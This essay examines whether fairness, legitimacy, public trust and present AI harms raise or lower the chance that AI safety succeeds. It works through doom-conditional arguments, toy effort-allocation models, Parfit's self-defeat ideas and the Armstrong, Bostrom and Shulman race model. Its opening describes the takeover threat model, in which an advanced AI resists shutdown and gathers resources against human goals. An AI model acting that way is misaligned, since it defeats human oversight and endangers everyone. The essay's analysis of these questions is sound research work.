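# Do legitimacy, fairness and present-day harms affect whether AI safety succeeds?

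## The claim that only control matters

Among researchers and advocates working on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), those in AI safety worry mainly about catastrophic or extinction-level risks from advanced AI, while those in AI ethics worry mainly about harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. Some in AI safety argue that if advanced AI may kill everyone, only keeping it under control matters, and fairness, public trust and today's harms can wait. One reply is that those things matter in themselves. Another is that neglecting them might make extinction more likely, which would give even someone who cares only about survival a reason to address them.

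Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety back to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) describes the basic fear that people can build a machine far better than themselves at the skills needed to take over the world, and may do so fairly soon. Unless they make sure its goals match human ones, it may end up with different goals and put those first. The goals needn't be malicious, since almost any goal gives a capable machine reason to resist shutdown and gather resources. Alignment means giving an AI the right goals. Control is a broader aim, which is to keep advanced AI systems from acting against human direction by any technical or political method, such as a training technique or a treaty.

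AI ethics starts from systems already in use. Häggström's list of its topics includes biased decisions, deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio), loss of privacy and AI's energy use. Roytburg and Miller see a deeper difference between AI ethics and AI safety in how each explains a failure. Suppose a bank's lending model turns down too many applicants from one district. A safety researcher tends to suspect a badly specified objective. An ethics researcher suspects that the model has copied and spread an old inequality, and asks who chose the objective.

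AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by their vocabulary and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model rate 3,555 papers for engagement with the other field, and it rated 95.4% as disengaged. That figure makes the divide seem worse than it is, because there is no particular reason for a paper on how models game their rewards to mention biased lending, and researchers tried to discredit the other side in only 32 papers. In Roytburg and Miller's collection, about half of the researchers with at least two papers had used both fields' vocabularies.

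People disagree about what "AI safety" should mean. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the term should cover all harms from AI, including bias and misinformation. Albergotti (2024) reports in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that Yudkowsky wants one name for stopping AI from killing everyone and a different one for getting banks' AI to lend fairly. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that the foundational work on safety had always used a broad definition. Whoever is right about the history, the narrow sense is the useful one for asking whether fairness helps or hinders survival, because the broad sense makes fairness part of safety by definition.

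### How the argument runs

The premises are clearest in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of task, will kill us all. Yudkowsky sets a low bar for success, writing that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". He would accept a powerful AGI that did one vital job with less than a fifty percent chance of killing over a billion people.

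He thinks we are on course to miss even that bar, partly for two reasons. Developers must succeed on the first critical try, because a failure at a dangerous level of capability would leave nobody to learn from it. They also have limited time. He roughly estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. So he thinks the leader can't just build something weak and harmless, but must carry out a pivotal act, a single large action, usually by one AI developer, intended to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips that run AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it to convey how much power a pivotal act would take.

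These are claims about how hard the problem is. Getting from them to a view about fairness or public trust takes further steps, and doom-conditional reasoning supplies them. The term means arguing that because AI may kill everyone, we can set aside any concern other than preventing that. In its strongest form it goes something like this:

1. Developers will probably be able to build AI that far exceeds people at the skills needed to take power, perhaps soon.
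2. Unless somebody has learned to control it, such AI may well kill everyone.
3. Extinction is permanent, so nobody gets a second try.
4. Time is short, because other developers will soon catch up with the leader.
5. Fairness, trust and everything else people value need living people. The gap between extinction and survival is therefore far larger than the gap between a just surviving world and an unjust one.
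6. Effort, attention and political goodwill are scarce, and spending them on other concerns leaves less for control.
7. Therefore, until control is secure, people should set every other concern aside.

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can still make the argument, given how much is at stake. They can also accept that discrimination and deepfakes are real and bad.

Manifestos arguing that only control matters are rare. The full conclusion turns up more often in conversation, as an attitude and a few stock retorts. Häggström, who says his own sympathies are with AI safety, expected the safety and ethics camps to accuse each other of stealing attention about equally. He found that calls for the other side to leave the limelight came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, and he found little from the safety side beyond the occasional snide remark. A 2025 position paper from AlgorithmWatch,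 an organisation that works on present harms, describes the view that possible extinction "dwarfs the significance of all other problems", but that view goes no further than premise 5.

### The poisoned banana

One of those retorts is a reply to the question "aligned with whom?", meaning whose goals engineers will pick if they learn to make an AI share human goals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), reports that people who share Yudkowsky's outlook find the question exasperating. They have just explained that everyone is about to die, and the listener is thinking about "monkey politics". Their retort is "You're fighting over the poisoned banana!", meaning that if the AI kills everyone, it makes no difference who got to choose its goals.

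Carlsmith partly agrees. He calls the question potentially divisive and thinks it could spur a race, since people who expect the winner's values to rule will want to win. He adds that the question won't matter if we all die. He compares the situation to *Game of Thrones*, where an army of the dead marches on the living while Queen Cersei stays home to secure her family's throne. He thinks people sometimes need to set disputes aside to face a shared threat, and he harshly criticizes anyone who behaves like Cersei.

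Carlsmith still thinks the question "aligned with whom?" is worth asking. People's values differ too, and any one person with unlimited power over the future might be frightening. We live together tolerably well because checks and balances mostly keep our neighbours from becoming dictators. On this view, a good part of the alignment problem is about the balance of power, though "aligned with whom?" is a clumsy way to raise it. He adds that dividing power among many AIs wouldn't be enough, because if none of them cares about people, the people may still die.

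*some biases and selection effects in ai risk discourse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, holds that nearly all the value at stake lies in getting a utopia instead of universal death, and very little in getting the right utopia. One commenter answers that some people's utopias may be worse than death by other people's lights. This challenges premise 5, which depends on the unstated assumption that every surviving world is decent enough to count as a win. Another commenter accepts a version of the banana analogy in which the banana is radioactive, and agrees that people need to hear about the radiation. But the commenter argues that once they have heard, the question "which monkey?" returns, because somebody will have to do the aligning and choose the goals. The commenter warns that if safety people keep furiously dismissing that question, the other side will stop listening to them about radiation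 as well.

This is one commenter's guess about how people react, and the thread contains no data to support it. But it points to a weakness in the metaphor. The monkeys' quarrel has no effect on the poison, while a human dispute over who should control AI might affect how dangerous it is, because people who can't agree on that may not agree to have it tested either.

### Three claims that run together

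The claim that only control matters can mean at least three things, and someone can accept the first without the second, or the first two without the third.

The weakest version of this claim is that survival outweighs other goals. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, believes something like this. In a remark that Häggström quotes, Hinton ranks the threat from digital intelligence above bias and discrimination, but he also says that people need to confront those problems urgently.

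The next claim is that any additional hour or dollar should go to control. This doesn't follow from the first claim, because it depends on what that hour or dollar would achieve. An hour spent on a hopeless line of control research achieves nothing, however much survival is worth. Nate Soares makes the best current case for the claim in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the online supplement to his 2025 book with Yudkowsky. He argues that the remedies for deepfakes, or even for AI-assisted bioterrorism, are quite different from the remedies for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and that there may be no time to lead the public gradually from those problems to superintelligence. He grants that the other problems are real, that the overlap "isn't zero", and that pointing to the overlap could win support.

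The strongest claim, step 7, is that other concerns need not enter the decision at all. Premises 1 to 6 don't establish this. They would if the other concerns had no effect on the chance of achieving control, but that is a further premise about how politics and institutions work, and people who reason this way seldom state it. According to the instrumental reply, that premise is false, and we must count the other concerns because they change the chance of survival. If the reply is right, doom-conditional reasoning is self-undermining, meaning that following it makes its own goal less likely.

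Soares doesn't appear to hold the strongest version of this claim. His first objection to playing down extinction is that it's dishonest, that people are good at spotting dishonesty, and that a speaker who gets caught looks like a poor ally and an unreliable source. So although he thinks superintelligence will kill everyone, he still argues from public trust and alliances. It's hard to see how he could avoid doing so. *AGI Ruin* relied on a pivotal act by whoever built AGI first, but the supplement relies on elected officials to stop the race, and they need voters' support.

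### A complaint from inside AI safety

Some people in the field think the strongest claim is harmful even before anyone acts on it. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, another LessWrong post, describes a mood of urgency and overwhelming importance around alignment that distorts thinking and makes it harder for people to change their minds. Its example is a safety researcher who is fairly sure alignment will turn out to be easy. Colleagues ask whether he is more than 99% sure and, if not, whether he shouldn't keep working for the sake of the remaining 1%. The post accepts that 1% of something huge is still huge, but argues that something ought to change when a person's top priority has arguably become a hundred times less important. It suggests that a response which never allows for such a change is bad for people's well-being as well as their judgement.

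One reply objects that alignment by default is a minority opinion and that nobody knows how hard the problem is. But it also says that societal issues around AI "could be crucial for success", so the two sides are closer than they look. The original poster then argues that people who focus on the worst case, with little time and a sudden jump in capability, are drawn to plans that would otherwise look reckless, such as having one trustworthy project beat everyone else to AGI. The poster says this idea led to OpenAI. If any of the worst-case assumptions is wrong, more cooperative plans tend to do better. All this rests on one insider's impressions, but it is plausible that an assumption about what matters turns into a habit of considering only certain plans.

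### What the argument sets aside

People who claim that only control matters usually dismiss five things. The examples below show only how each could affect survival, and whether any of them has much effect is an empirical question.

A person or body has legitimacy when the people affected by its decisions accept its right to make them, even if they dislike the decisions. Most drivers who resent a speed limit still mostly keep to it. A regulator that orders a dangerous AI model off the market also relies on people complying with decisions they dislike. If the hospitals and firms using the model think the regulator has no right to decide, some will sue and some will keep a copy running.

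Public trust is people's belief that an actor is honest and competent and will do as it says. It differs from legitimacy, since you can trust a doctor's advice without accepting that the doctor has the right to give you orders. If a government institute warns that a new model could help someone make a virus, but its last two warnings came to nothing, people may dismiss this one as another false alarm.

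Present-day harms are damage from AI systems already in use, including harm to children, job loss, bias, deepfakes and surveillance. If a father calls his representative because a chatbot harmed his daughter, the representative has a reason to vote for a bill that also requires developers to test for catastrophic risks. But the committee might spend its only afternoon on chatbots and not discuss catastrophic risks at all.

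Fairness has no agreed definition, but most versions concern how AI's benefits, burdens and power are divided among people, and whether those who lose out could reasonably accept the division. For example, an international cap on AI systems at their present size would favor the country in the lead, so the country in second place might refuse to sign, or sign and cheat.

A coalition consists of groups with different aims that act together on a shared demand. For example, several groups might oppose pre-emption, a national law or order that overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. A parents' group wants to save its state's chatbot law, a union wants to save a law on automated firing, and safety researchers want to save a testing requirement. They can all lobby the same senator without agreeing about extinction, but they might settle on a demand too weak to prevent it. Soares says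 he has spent years watching friends in policy draw attention to lesser dangers such as AI-assisted bioterrorism, and as far as he can tell, this has produced nothing that would stop anyone from building superintelligence.

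## Why the other concerns come back into the calculation

Suppose an organisation is deciding how much effort to put into public trust, one of the concerns that doom-conditional reasoning sets aside. Write x for the amount of effort. Each unit does some good now, worth b, and people enjoy that good even if everyone dies later. Write p(x) for the chance of survival, which may depend on x, and S for the value of survival. If people do survive, each unit also leaves them a slightly better world, worth w. Extinction counts as zero. The expected value is then

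V = bx + p(x)(S + wx)

Whether another unit of effort is worthwhile depends on the slope of V, or how much V changes when x grows a little:

b + p(x)w + p′(x)(S + wx)

Here p′(x) is the change in the chance of survival for each extra unit of effort. The slope is the sum of the good done now, the expected good to survivors, and a survival term, which is p′(x) multiplied by the value of survival.

Doom-conditional reasoning drops b and p(x)w because they are tiny beside S. But S is also part of the survival term, so that term grows with the stakes. Suppose, for illustration, that b and w are each 1, S is 1,000, the chance of survival is one half, and a unit of effort adds one percentage point to it. At zero effort, the parts of the slope are then 1, 0.5 and 10. If survival becomes a thousand times more valuable, the first two stay the same and the third becomes 10,000.

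In this simplest form, the instrumental reply doesn't establish that trust helps. If p′(x) is zero, the survival term is zero and ignoring trust does little harm. If p′(x) is negative, high stakes count heavily against the effort. For example, a campaign that persuades people to trust a careless developer might help that developer release a dangerous model sooner.

People who agree about the stakes can disagree about whether openness raises or lowers p(x). In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, wants developers to publish how they train and align their most advanced systems. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with him, this would speed up safety research, expose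 dangerous practices and make the deal easier to enforce. A commenter on *AI 2040* who shares his aim of preventing extinction wants penalties for spreading advanced AI research, because a published algorithm might let anyone build superhuman AI on modest hardware. One of the scenario's authors replied that restricting speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

Andrew Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, gave an early argument that work on these other concerns helps AI safety. He uses "governance demands" to mean social and political pressure for AI to have or avoid certain effects, such as "AI should be fair" and "AI should not lead to human extinction". A company can resist a demand by claiming that nobody knows how to meet it, and the claim is more believable if the necessary algorithms are ten years away than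 if they are one year away. Researchers who publish a working method take that excuse away. Critch thinks fairness research does this for a demand the public already makes, and so strengthens the broader idea that society may make demands of AI developers. Similarly, he argues that because the European Union already has a data protection law, lawmakers can improve it without first arguing about whether to regulate at all.

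Critch gave fairness research 6 out of 10 for helpfulness against extinction-level risks, but gave preference learning, which sounds much closer to control, only 1. He calls the scores entirely subjective. He also uses "legitimize" more narrowly than most people talking about legitimacy, to mean making it widely known that a demand is likely to become a legal or professional standard. People can know that without accepting anyone's right to decide.

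Even the concession that w is tiny may be too generous. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, divide an action's value in much the same way as the formula does. Its "existential impact" comes from changing the chance of catastrophe, and its "trajectory impact" comes from changing how good the world is if catastrophe doesn't happen. Their target is Bostrom's rule of thumb Maxipok, which tells people to maximize the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. (Permanent global totalitarianism counts as a catastrophe too, so the rule already makes room for the very worst injustice.)

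MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world where small terrorist groups can make viruses that would kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also make the future permanently 5% worse, through more authoritarian control and less diversity. If the future without that government is worth 100, refusing it has an expected value of 99, while accepting it gives a certain 95. Under Maxipok, we should accept it, even though refusing has the higher expected value. We could safely ignore trajectory impact if every likely future were either nearly worthless or about as good as possible, but MacAskill and Assadi doubt this, partly because groups with very different values may divide the future's resources among themselves. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the article, objects that their precise version of the rule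 is much stronger than the one its supporters had in mind. This dispute is separate from the one about p(x), and the instrumental reply doesn't depend on it, because that reply is aimed at someone who doesn't care at all how good the surviving world is.

### When the effort has to come from somewhere

So far we have assumed that the extra effort takes nothing away from other work. In practice it does, so p′(x) has to include any loss from putting less effort into control. The doom-conditional argument is right on this point.

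An invented example shows how much depends on it. An organisation has ten units of effort and puts k units into control and x units into trust. Survival needs two things. Somebody has to find a method that keeps advanced AI under control, and the chance of that is 0.06k. Developers and governments then have to adopt the method, and the chance of that is 0.2 + 0.06x. The chance of survival is the product:

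p = 0.06k × (0.2 + 0.06x), where k + x = 10

If the organisation puts everything into control, it has a 60% chance of finding a method and a 20% chance of getting it adopted, so the chance of survival is 12%. The best split is about 6.7 units for control and 3.3 for trust, which gives each step a 40% chance and raises the chance of survival to 16%.

Now suppose people would probably adopt a working method anyway, so the chance of adoption is 0.8 + 0.02x. Putting everything into control gives a 60% times 80%, or 48%, chance of success, and every unit moved to trust lowers that chance.

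| Units for control and trust | Survival if adoption is 0.2 + 0.06x | Survival if adoption is 0.8 + 0.02x |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 12% | 48% |
| 6.7 and 3.3 | 16% | 35% |
| 5 and 5 | 15% | 27% |
| 3.3 and 6.7 | 12% | 19% |
| 0 and 10 | 0% | 0% |

Moving the first unit from control to trust always cuts the chance of finding a method by a tenth. Where adoption is unlikely, that unit raises the chance of adoption by almost a third, from 20% to 26%, but where adoption is likely, it raises the chance only from 80% to 82%. When each unit changes these chances by the same amount, as here, spending on trust is worthwhile only if putting all ten units into it would more than double the chance of adoption. The organisation can overspend on trust even where adoption is unlikely. With 6.7 units on trust, its chance of success falls back to 12%, the same as with none, and with all ten it has no chance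 of finding a method.

We multiply because both steps are necessary. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* similarly lists eight conditions that must all hold for Google's April 2025 safety plan to work. Even if each condition is probable, the plan as a whole may be much less likely to succeed.

Multiplying these two chances assumes that neither affects the other, but in practice people may be more likely to adopt a method that visibly works. Critch argues that researchers who show that a demand can be met have already done some of the political work of getting it accepted. Someone who expects one developer to carry out a pivotal act might put the chance of adoption near 100%, since nobody else would have to agree. Critics think that seeking such power would itself raise the danger.

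### What self-defeat refutes

If adoption really is unlikely, an organisation that ignores trust gets a 12% chance of survival when it could have had 16%. Its reasoning undermines its own goal, but this doesn't show that caring only about survival is self-refuting.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls a theory indirectly self-defeating for a person if they achieve the aims it gives them less well, on the whole, by trying to achieve them. His main example is the theory that each of us has most reason to do whatever is best for ourselves. Someone who follows this theory might steal whenever he expects not to be caught, but misjudge his chances and keep getting punished. Parfit thinks such cases are no objection to the theory, because the thief fails through his own incompetence.

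Parfit is more interested in people whose motives hurt them even though they never misjudge anything. Kate, a writer, cares so much about her books that she works until she collapses and becomes depressed. She could avoid the collapses only by caring much less, but then her work would bore her and she would be less happy overall. So Kate would be worse off if she never did anything that made her less happy. Parfit argues that even this doesn't refute the theory, because it requires Kate to have whatever motives will make her life go best, not to become such a person. He compares the theory to a doctor who shouldn't be blamed if a patient ignores advice to move to a healthier climate and dies.

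Likewise, someone whose only aim is to make survival as likely as possible doesn't have to ignore trust. If ignoring it makes survival less likely, that aim is a reason to stop. They can give up the policy of setting other concerns aside without changing their aim.

Parfit also describes theories that are directly self-defeating, meaning that if everyone successfully follows the theory, everyone does worse by its standards. In an overfished sea, each fisherman may do better by trying to catch more, but if they all try, they all do worse. Parfit shows that this can't happen to a theory that gives everybody the same aim, and everybody can share the aim of human survival. But if each company aims to be the one in control, their aims differ, and rival developers who all pursue control may leave everyone less safe.

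*On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008) disputes Parfit's view that a theory that defeats itself only indirectly need not be faulty. If Parfit is wrong, people who care only about survival may have a deeper problem. The instrumental reply doesn't depend on that conclusion, since its point is only that they should pursue their own aim better.

These points affect the three versions of "only control matters" differently. The claim that survival outweighs other goals still holds, and the reply relies on it, because the survival term stands out only if S is very large. Whether the next hour or dollar should go to control depends on the facts. It should if adoption is already likely, but perhaps not if adoption is unlikely and trust would change that. The argument that other concerns need not enter the decision at all fails on logic alone, because the size of the stakes does not determine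 p′(x). An organisation may be right to spend nothing on trust, but it needs some idea of how likely adoption is to know that.

### Short timelines

Someone who expects superintelligence within two or three years may accept the formula but object that trust grows too slowly to help. This is a good objection because it concerns the size of p′(x) before the deadline. In the example where adoption starts at 20%, if the deadline halves what each unit of trust achieves, the best amount to spend on trust falls from 3.3 units to 1.7. The chance of survival is then 12.5%, barely above the 12% from ignoring trust. If the deadline cuts the effect of trust to a third, the best amount to spend on it is zero.

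But a deadline hurts technical research too. If it halves the chance of finding a method and doesn't affect trust, the best split is still 6.7 to 3.3, though the chance of survival falls to 8%. So the objector has to argue that the shortage of time hurts trust more than it hurts control, not just that time is short. That may well be true of a ten-year programme of public consultation, but it is much less plausible for avoiding a lie that a journalist could expose next month, because people can lose trust much faster than they earn it.

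Some people with short timelines have chosen politics anyway. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless governments act, and the project recommends an agreement between rival powers. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it counts massive job loss and concentrated power among the safety problems that a slower pace would ease. It also wants several companies in several countries to reach similar levels of capability, so that no one gets an overwhelming lead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, has also moved toward politics. In its 2024 strategy update, it expected policy and communications to become a higher priority than research.

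These choices are weak evidence that politics will work, because they only reflect what some very worried people believe. The commenter who wants penalties for spreading AI research puts the chance of extinction or loss of control at 98% if the leading developers carry on roughly as they have, and sees too little political will today to stop them. The commenter still advises preparing for the unlikely case in which a lot of political will appears quickly, since that is one of the likelier ways for humanity to get lucky.

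### Effects too uncertain to count

Trust may well affect survival, and uncertainty about how much is not a good reason to leave it out of the calculation. Leaving it out amounts to guessing that the effect is zero, and we can usually make a better guess.

Suppose the organisation with ten units doesn't know whether adoption is likely or unlikely. If it thinks the two cases equally probable, it should still put everything into control, which gives an average chance of survival of 30%. It should start spending on trust once it is more than 60% confident that adoption is unlikely. At even odds, learning which case it faces before spending anything would raise the average to 32%. An increase of two percentage points in the chance that everyone alive survives would justify a good deal of research into politics and public opinion.

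People who reason conditional on doom also have weak grounds for this objection, because they ask others to act on a danger whose probability is itself very uncertain. Control research might also achieve nothing, so a fair comparison has to count the uncertainty on both sides.

I do not mean that any conceivable effect is enough, because then the reply would prove too much.

Whether a concern deserves a share of the budget depends on the average effect that funding it would have on survival, across all the possibilities, including the harmful ones. A tiny chance of helping isn't enough, because almost anything might affect survival a little. If there is no more reason to expect help than harm, the average is close to zero and the concern drops out of the calculation.

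### Suspicious convergence

In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Gregory Lewis imagines Oliver arguing that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor tells him that she mainly cares about human welfare, Oliver answers that it is best for human welfare too.

Eleanor has good reason to doubt him. Options that do well by one standard often do fairly well by another, but the same option seldom comes top by both. For example, the fastest servers in tennis are not the best players. One reason is that coming top by one standard usually means sacrificing something else, as when an athlete trains for throwing at the expense of running. Another is that there are many runners-up, and one of them will probably do better on whatever else the second standard rewards. Oliver may still be right, but it is more likely that he started from his love of opera and then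 looked for reasons to favour it.

The instrumental reply is only that some of these concerns affect survival enough to count, and Lewis says that weaker claims of overlap like this are much less suspect than strong ones. An AI ethics researcher who has spent ten years on biased lending, and who then concludes that working on it is also the best way to prevent extinction, is making the strong claim and looks a lot like Oliver. In the example where adoption is unlikely, the best amount to spend on trust is 3.3 units out of ten. Someone who values trust for its own sake would probably want to spend more.

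Lewis's reasoning is a problem for anyone who uses the reply to defend work they already do. If fairness work is justified because it makes survival more likely, people should pick the fairness work that does this best, and it will often not be the work that relieves the worst injustice. Correcting a lending model might change thousands of lives without making any government readier to sign a treaty. If someone starts to justify their projects by their effect on survival and the list of projects doesn't change, Eleanor should be suspicious again. Lewis also criticizes people who dismiss direct work on the far future as speculative when the indirect benefits of their own cause are speculative too.

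One of his tests for bias is whether people who met the two considerations in the opposite order reach the same conclusion. Critch passes it, since he formed his view of fairness research while writing about extinction-level risks, but he is only one person. *Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism* pairs the economist Tyler Cowen, who recommends economic growth for the sake of the long-term future, with Hauke Hillebrandt, who recommends it for the sake of global development. The post concludes that we shouldn't be surprised to find more such cases. Agreement from two starting points is better evidence than Oliver has, though growth is such a broad goal that it was always likely to appeal from both.

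The suspicion also applies to people who work on control, whose careers and friendships may depend on control coming first. Lewis could not think of good examples of the error among far-future causes. He attributed this either to his own bias or to the unusual sort of person who takes up such esoteric causes.

### Trust sought only as a means

The reply could be correct and still be hard to act on. If parents learn that a safety group supports protections for children only to win votes for something else, they may not trust the group, and its effort would then be wasted.

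In a story of Parfit's, his car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and he offers the only other driver a large reward to take him home. He can't pay until they get there, when paying will be worse for him, and he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. He can't lie convincingly, so the driver can tell that he won't pay and leaves him there all night. If he had been disposed to keep promises even when keeping them was worse for him, he would have got home.

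Suppose a safety group asks a parents' group to support a testing requirement this year and promises to support a chatbot law next year. The parents know the safety group will drop the chatbot law as soon as that seems to help survival, so they refuse, and the testing requirement fails.

Parfit's solution is to become trustworthy. Someone who cares only about survival has reason to start keeping promises without checking whether each one helps survival, if that makes allies willing to deal with them. They may even have reason to start caring about children's safety for its own sake. Parfit calls a theory self-effacing when, by its own standards, people should believe a different theory, and he argues that this doesn't make it false. But people can't change what they care about just because it would be useful. A safety group may find it easier to hire staff who already care about protecting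 children and give them real influence over its decisions.

The story also depends on the stranded man having nothing to offer in advance. He might have got his lift if he'd had a gold watch to leave as a deposit. Groups with different motives deal with each other all the time when each can check what the other does, and the parents could insist on putting the chatbot law and the testing requirement in the same bill. People can also trust an actor they know has its own motives, just as most people will trust a good plumber who is only there for the money. The problem is worst when a promise has to be kept later and nobody can enforce it.

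Hiding an instrumental motive would be riskier than having one. Critch tells researchers not to exaggerate how complete their solutions are, even where exaggeration would make a demand look more legitimate, because people would then learn to discount such claims. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI openly says it is blunt because it thinks bluntness has the best chance of success. It accepts that some people may ignore it or stop inviting it for a while, and expects to keep its reputation as "straight shooters". It isn't obvious that readers should trust MIRI less for being candid partly because it thinks candour works. A thought experiment about a desert can't settle how much real allies care about motives. A parent whose child was harmed by a chatbot may care much more than a trade association would.

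## Fairness between rivals: a model of the race to build AI

Besides keeping allies from passing a law, mistrust may lead rival developers to drop safety precautions to get ahead. A developer that expects decent treatment from the winner has less reason to take that risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model that lets us work out how much difference this could make.

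In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

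Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity measures only how much worse losing is than winning, so a team can have high enmity towards a rival it likes. For example, a company may fear that losing will bankrupt it, or a government may expect the winner to shut down its AI projects by force.

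### Two teams

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake by choosing a level just below s − 0.2. Overtaking is then worth about s − 0.2 to the follower, because that is the chance that its own AI works. Holding back is worth s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what the leader's success is worth to the follower. So the follower holds back as long as

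s(1 − e) ≥ s − 0.2

which simplifies to s ≤ 0.2/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while staying ahead, so it picks the highest level that satisfies this. For any lead, that gives the formula in the paper:

leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and (lead ÷ enmity)

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If the leader tried for 0.5, the follower could win with safety just under 0.3, and a 30% chance of success is better than a defeat worth nothing. The leader therefore has to cut safety to 0.2, where the follower could draw level only by giving up every precaution. With enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.4. With enmity of 0.2, the leader can choose full safety and there is no disaster. The risk falls across these cases only because the follower minds losing less, while the methods for controlling AI stay the same.

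### More teams and more information

The lead won't always be 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random and average over the results, for three different assumptions about what the teams know. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every capability |
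|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 44% | 19% |

Lowering enmity never makes the race more dangerous, but adding teams usually does. With five teams that all know each other's capabilities, the chances in the last column rise to 83%, 67% and 39%, because the top two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than the teams in a two-team race. So five teams with enmity of 0.5 are about as dangerous as two with enmity of 1. When teams know only their own capabilities, only weak teams take big risks. If capability also matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can make the race safer, because a larger field makes a weak winner less likely.

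Surprisingly, the race in this model is safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A leader that can see a rival close behind knows it has to cut precautions to stay ahead. A team without this information gains only a modest chance of winning from each cut, and if it would have won anyway, the cut adds risk for no benefit. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to knowing this little, since they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish test scores with each new model, so they know much more about each other.

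### Giving people less to fight over

To lower enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. "Friendly teams make friendly AIs," they write. Fairness could also help. If the follower can count on a good share of whatever the winner gains, it has less to lose by coming second, so the leader can be more careful. This is one way that fairness, which doom-conditional reasoning sets aside, could raise the chance of survival, the p(x) of the general formula.

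An early version of this idea predates the model. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the first superintelligence should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. One of his reasons was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over how to set the machine up.

He tests the proposal by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are clever enough to build a superintelligence and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was building the same machine. He would ignore advice to implement the Qur'an and accept only advice that he would want them to follow too. So they tell him to take everyone's wishes into account, and they do the same. Each side gives up the chance to impose its values and no longer has to fear that the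 other side will impose its own.

Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't know whether projects cautious enough to accept the argument would still have something to fight over. Hibbard (2005) complained in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* that this part of the essay discounts the politics that will come before superintelligence. He has a point, since Yudkowsky reaches his hopeful conclusion only after excluding every project whose leaders simply want to take over the world.

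The same essay contains an early argument similar to the poisoned banana retort. Yudkowsky compares arguing about an AI's goals, before anyone can give it goals reliably, to "planning the Victory Party After The Revolution". He thought such arguments were a distraction, but he also thought a plan that looked unfair could start a real fight. The two views are compatible if a developer settles on a fair answer early and then moves on to the technical work.

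In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed the common good principle, under which anyone who develops superintelligence should do so for the benefit of all humanity and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. For example, a firm could promise to pay its shareholders as usual until profits reached, say, a trillion dollars a year, and to divide anything above that equally among everyone alive. Bostrom thought firms could make this promise at almost no cost while such profits were still very unlikely.

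*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) outlines how such a contract might work. A firm that signs owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of the world's yearly output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. In the paper's example, a firm that makes $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion would have to give away about $488 billion, a little under a tenth of its profits. Apple would have owed nothing on its 2018 profits, which were about 0.06% of world output according to a longer report of the same name (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020).

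O'Keefe and colleagues' four main reasons for the clause are to address job losses, reduce inequality, smooth the transition to advanced AI and strengthen norms of responsible development. Slowing a race is not one of them. But in reply to the objection that governments should just tax the windfall, they add that spreading the money across borders could reduce hostile competition between countries.

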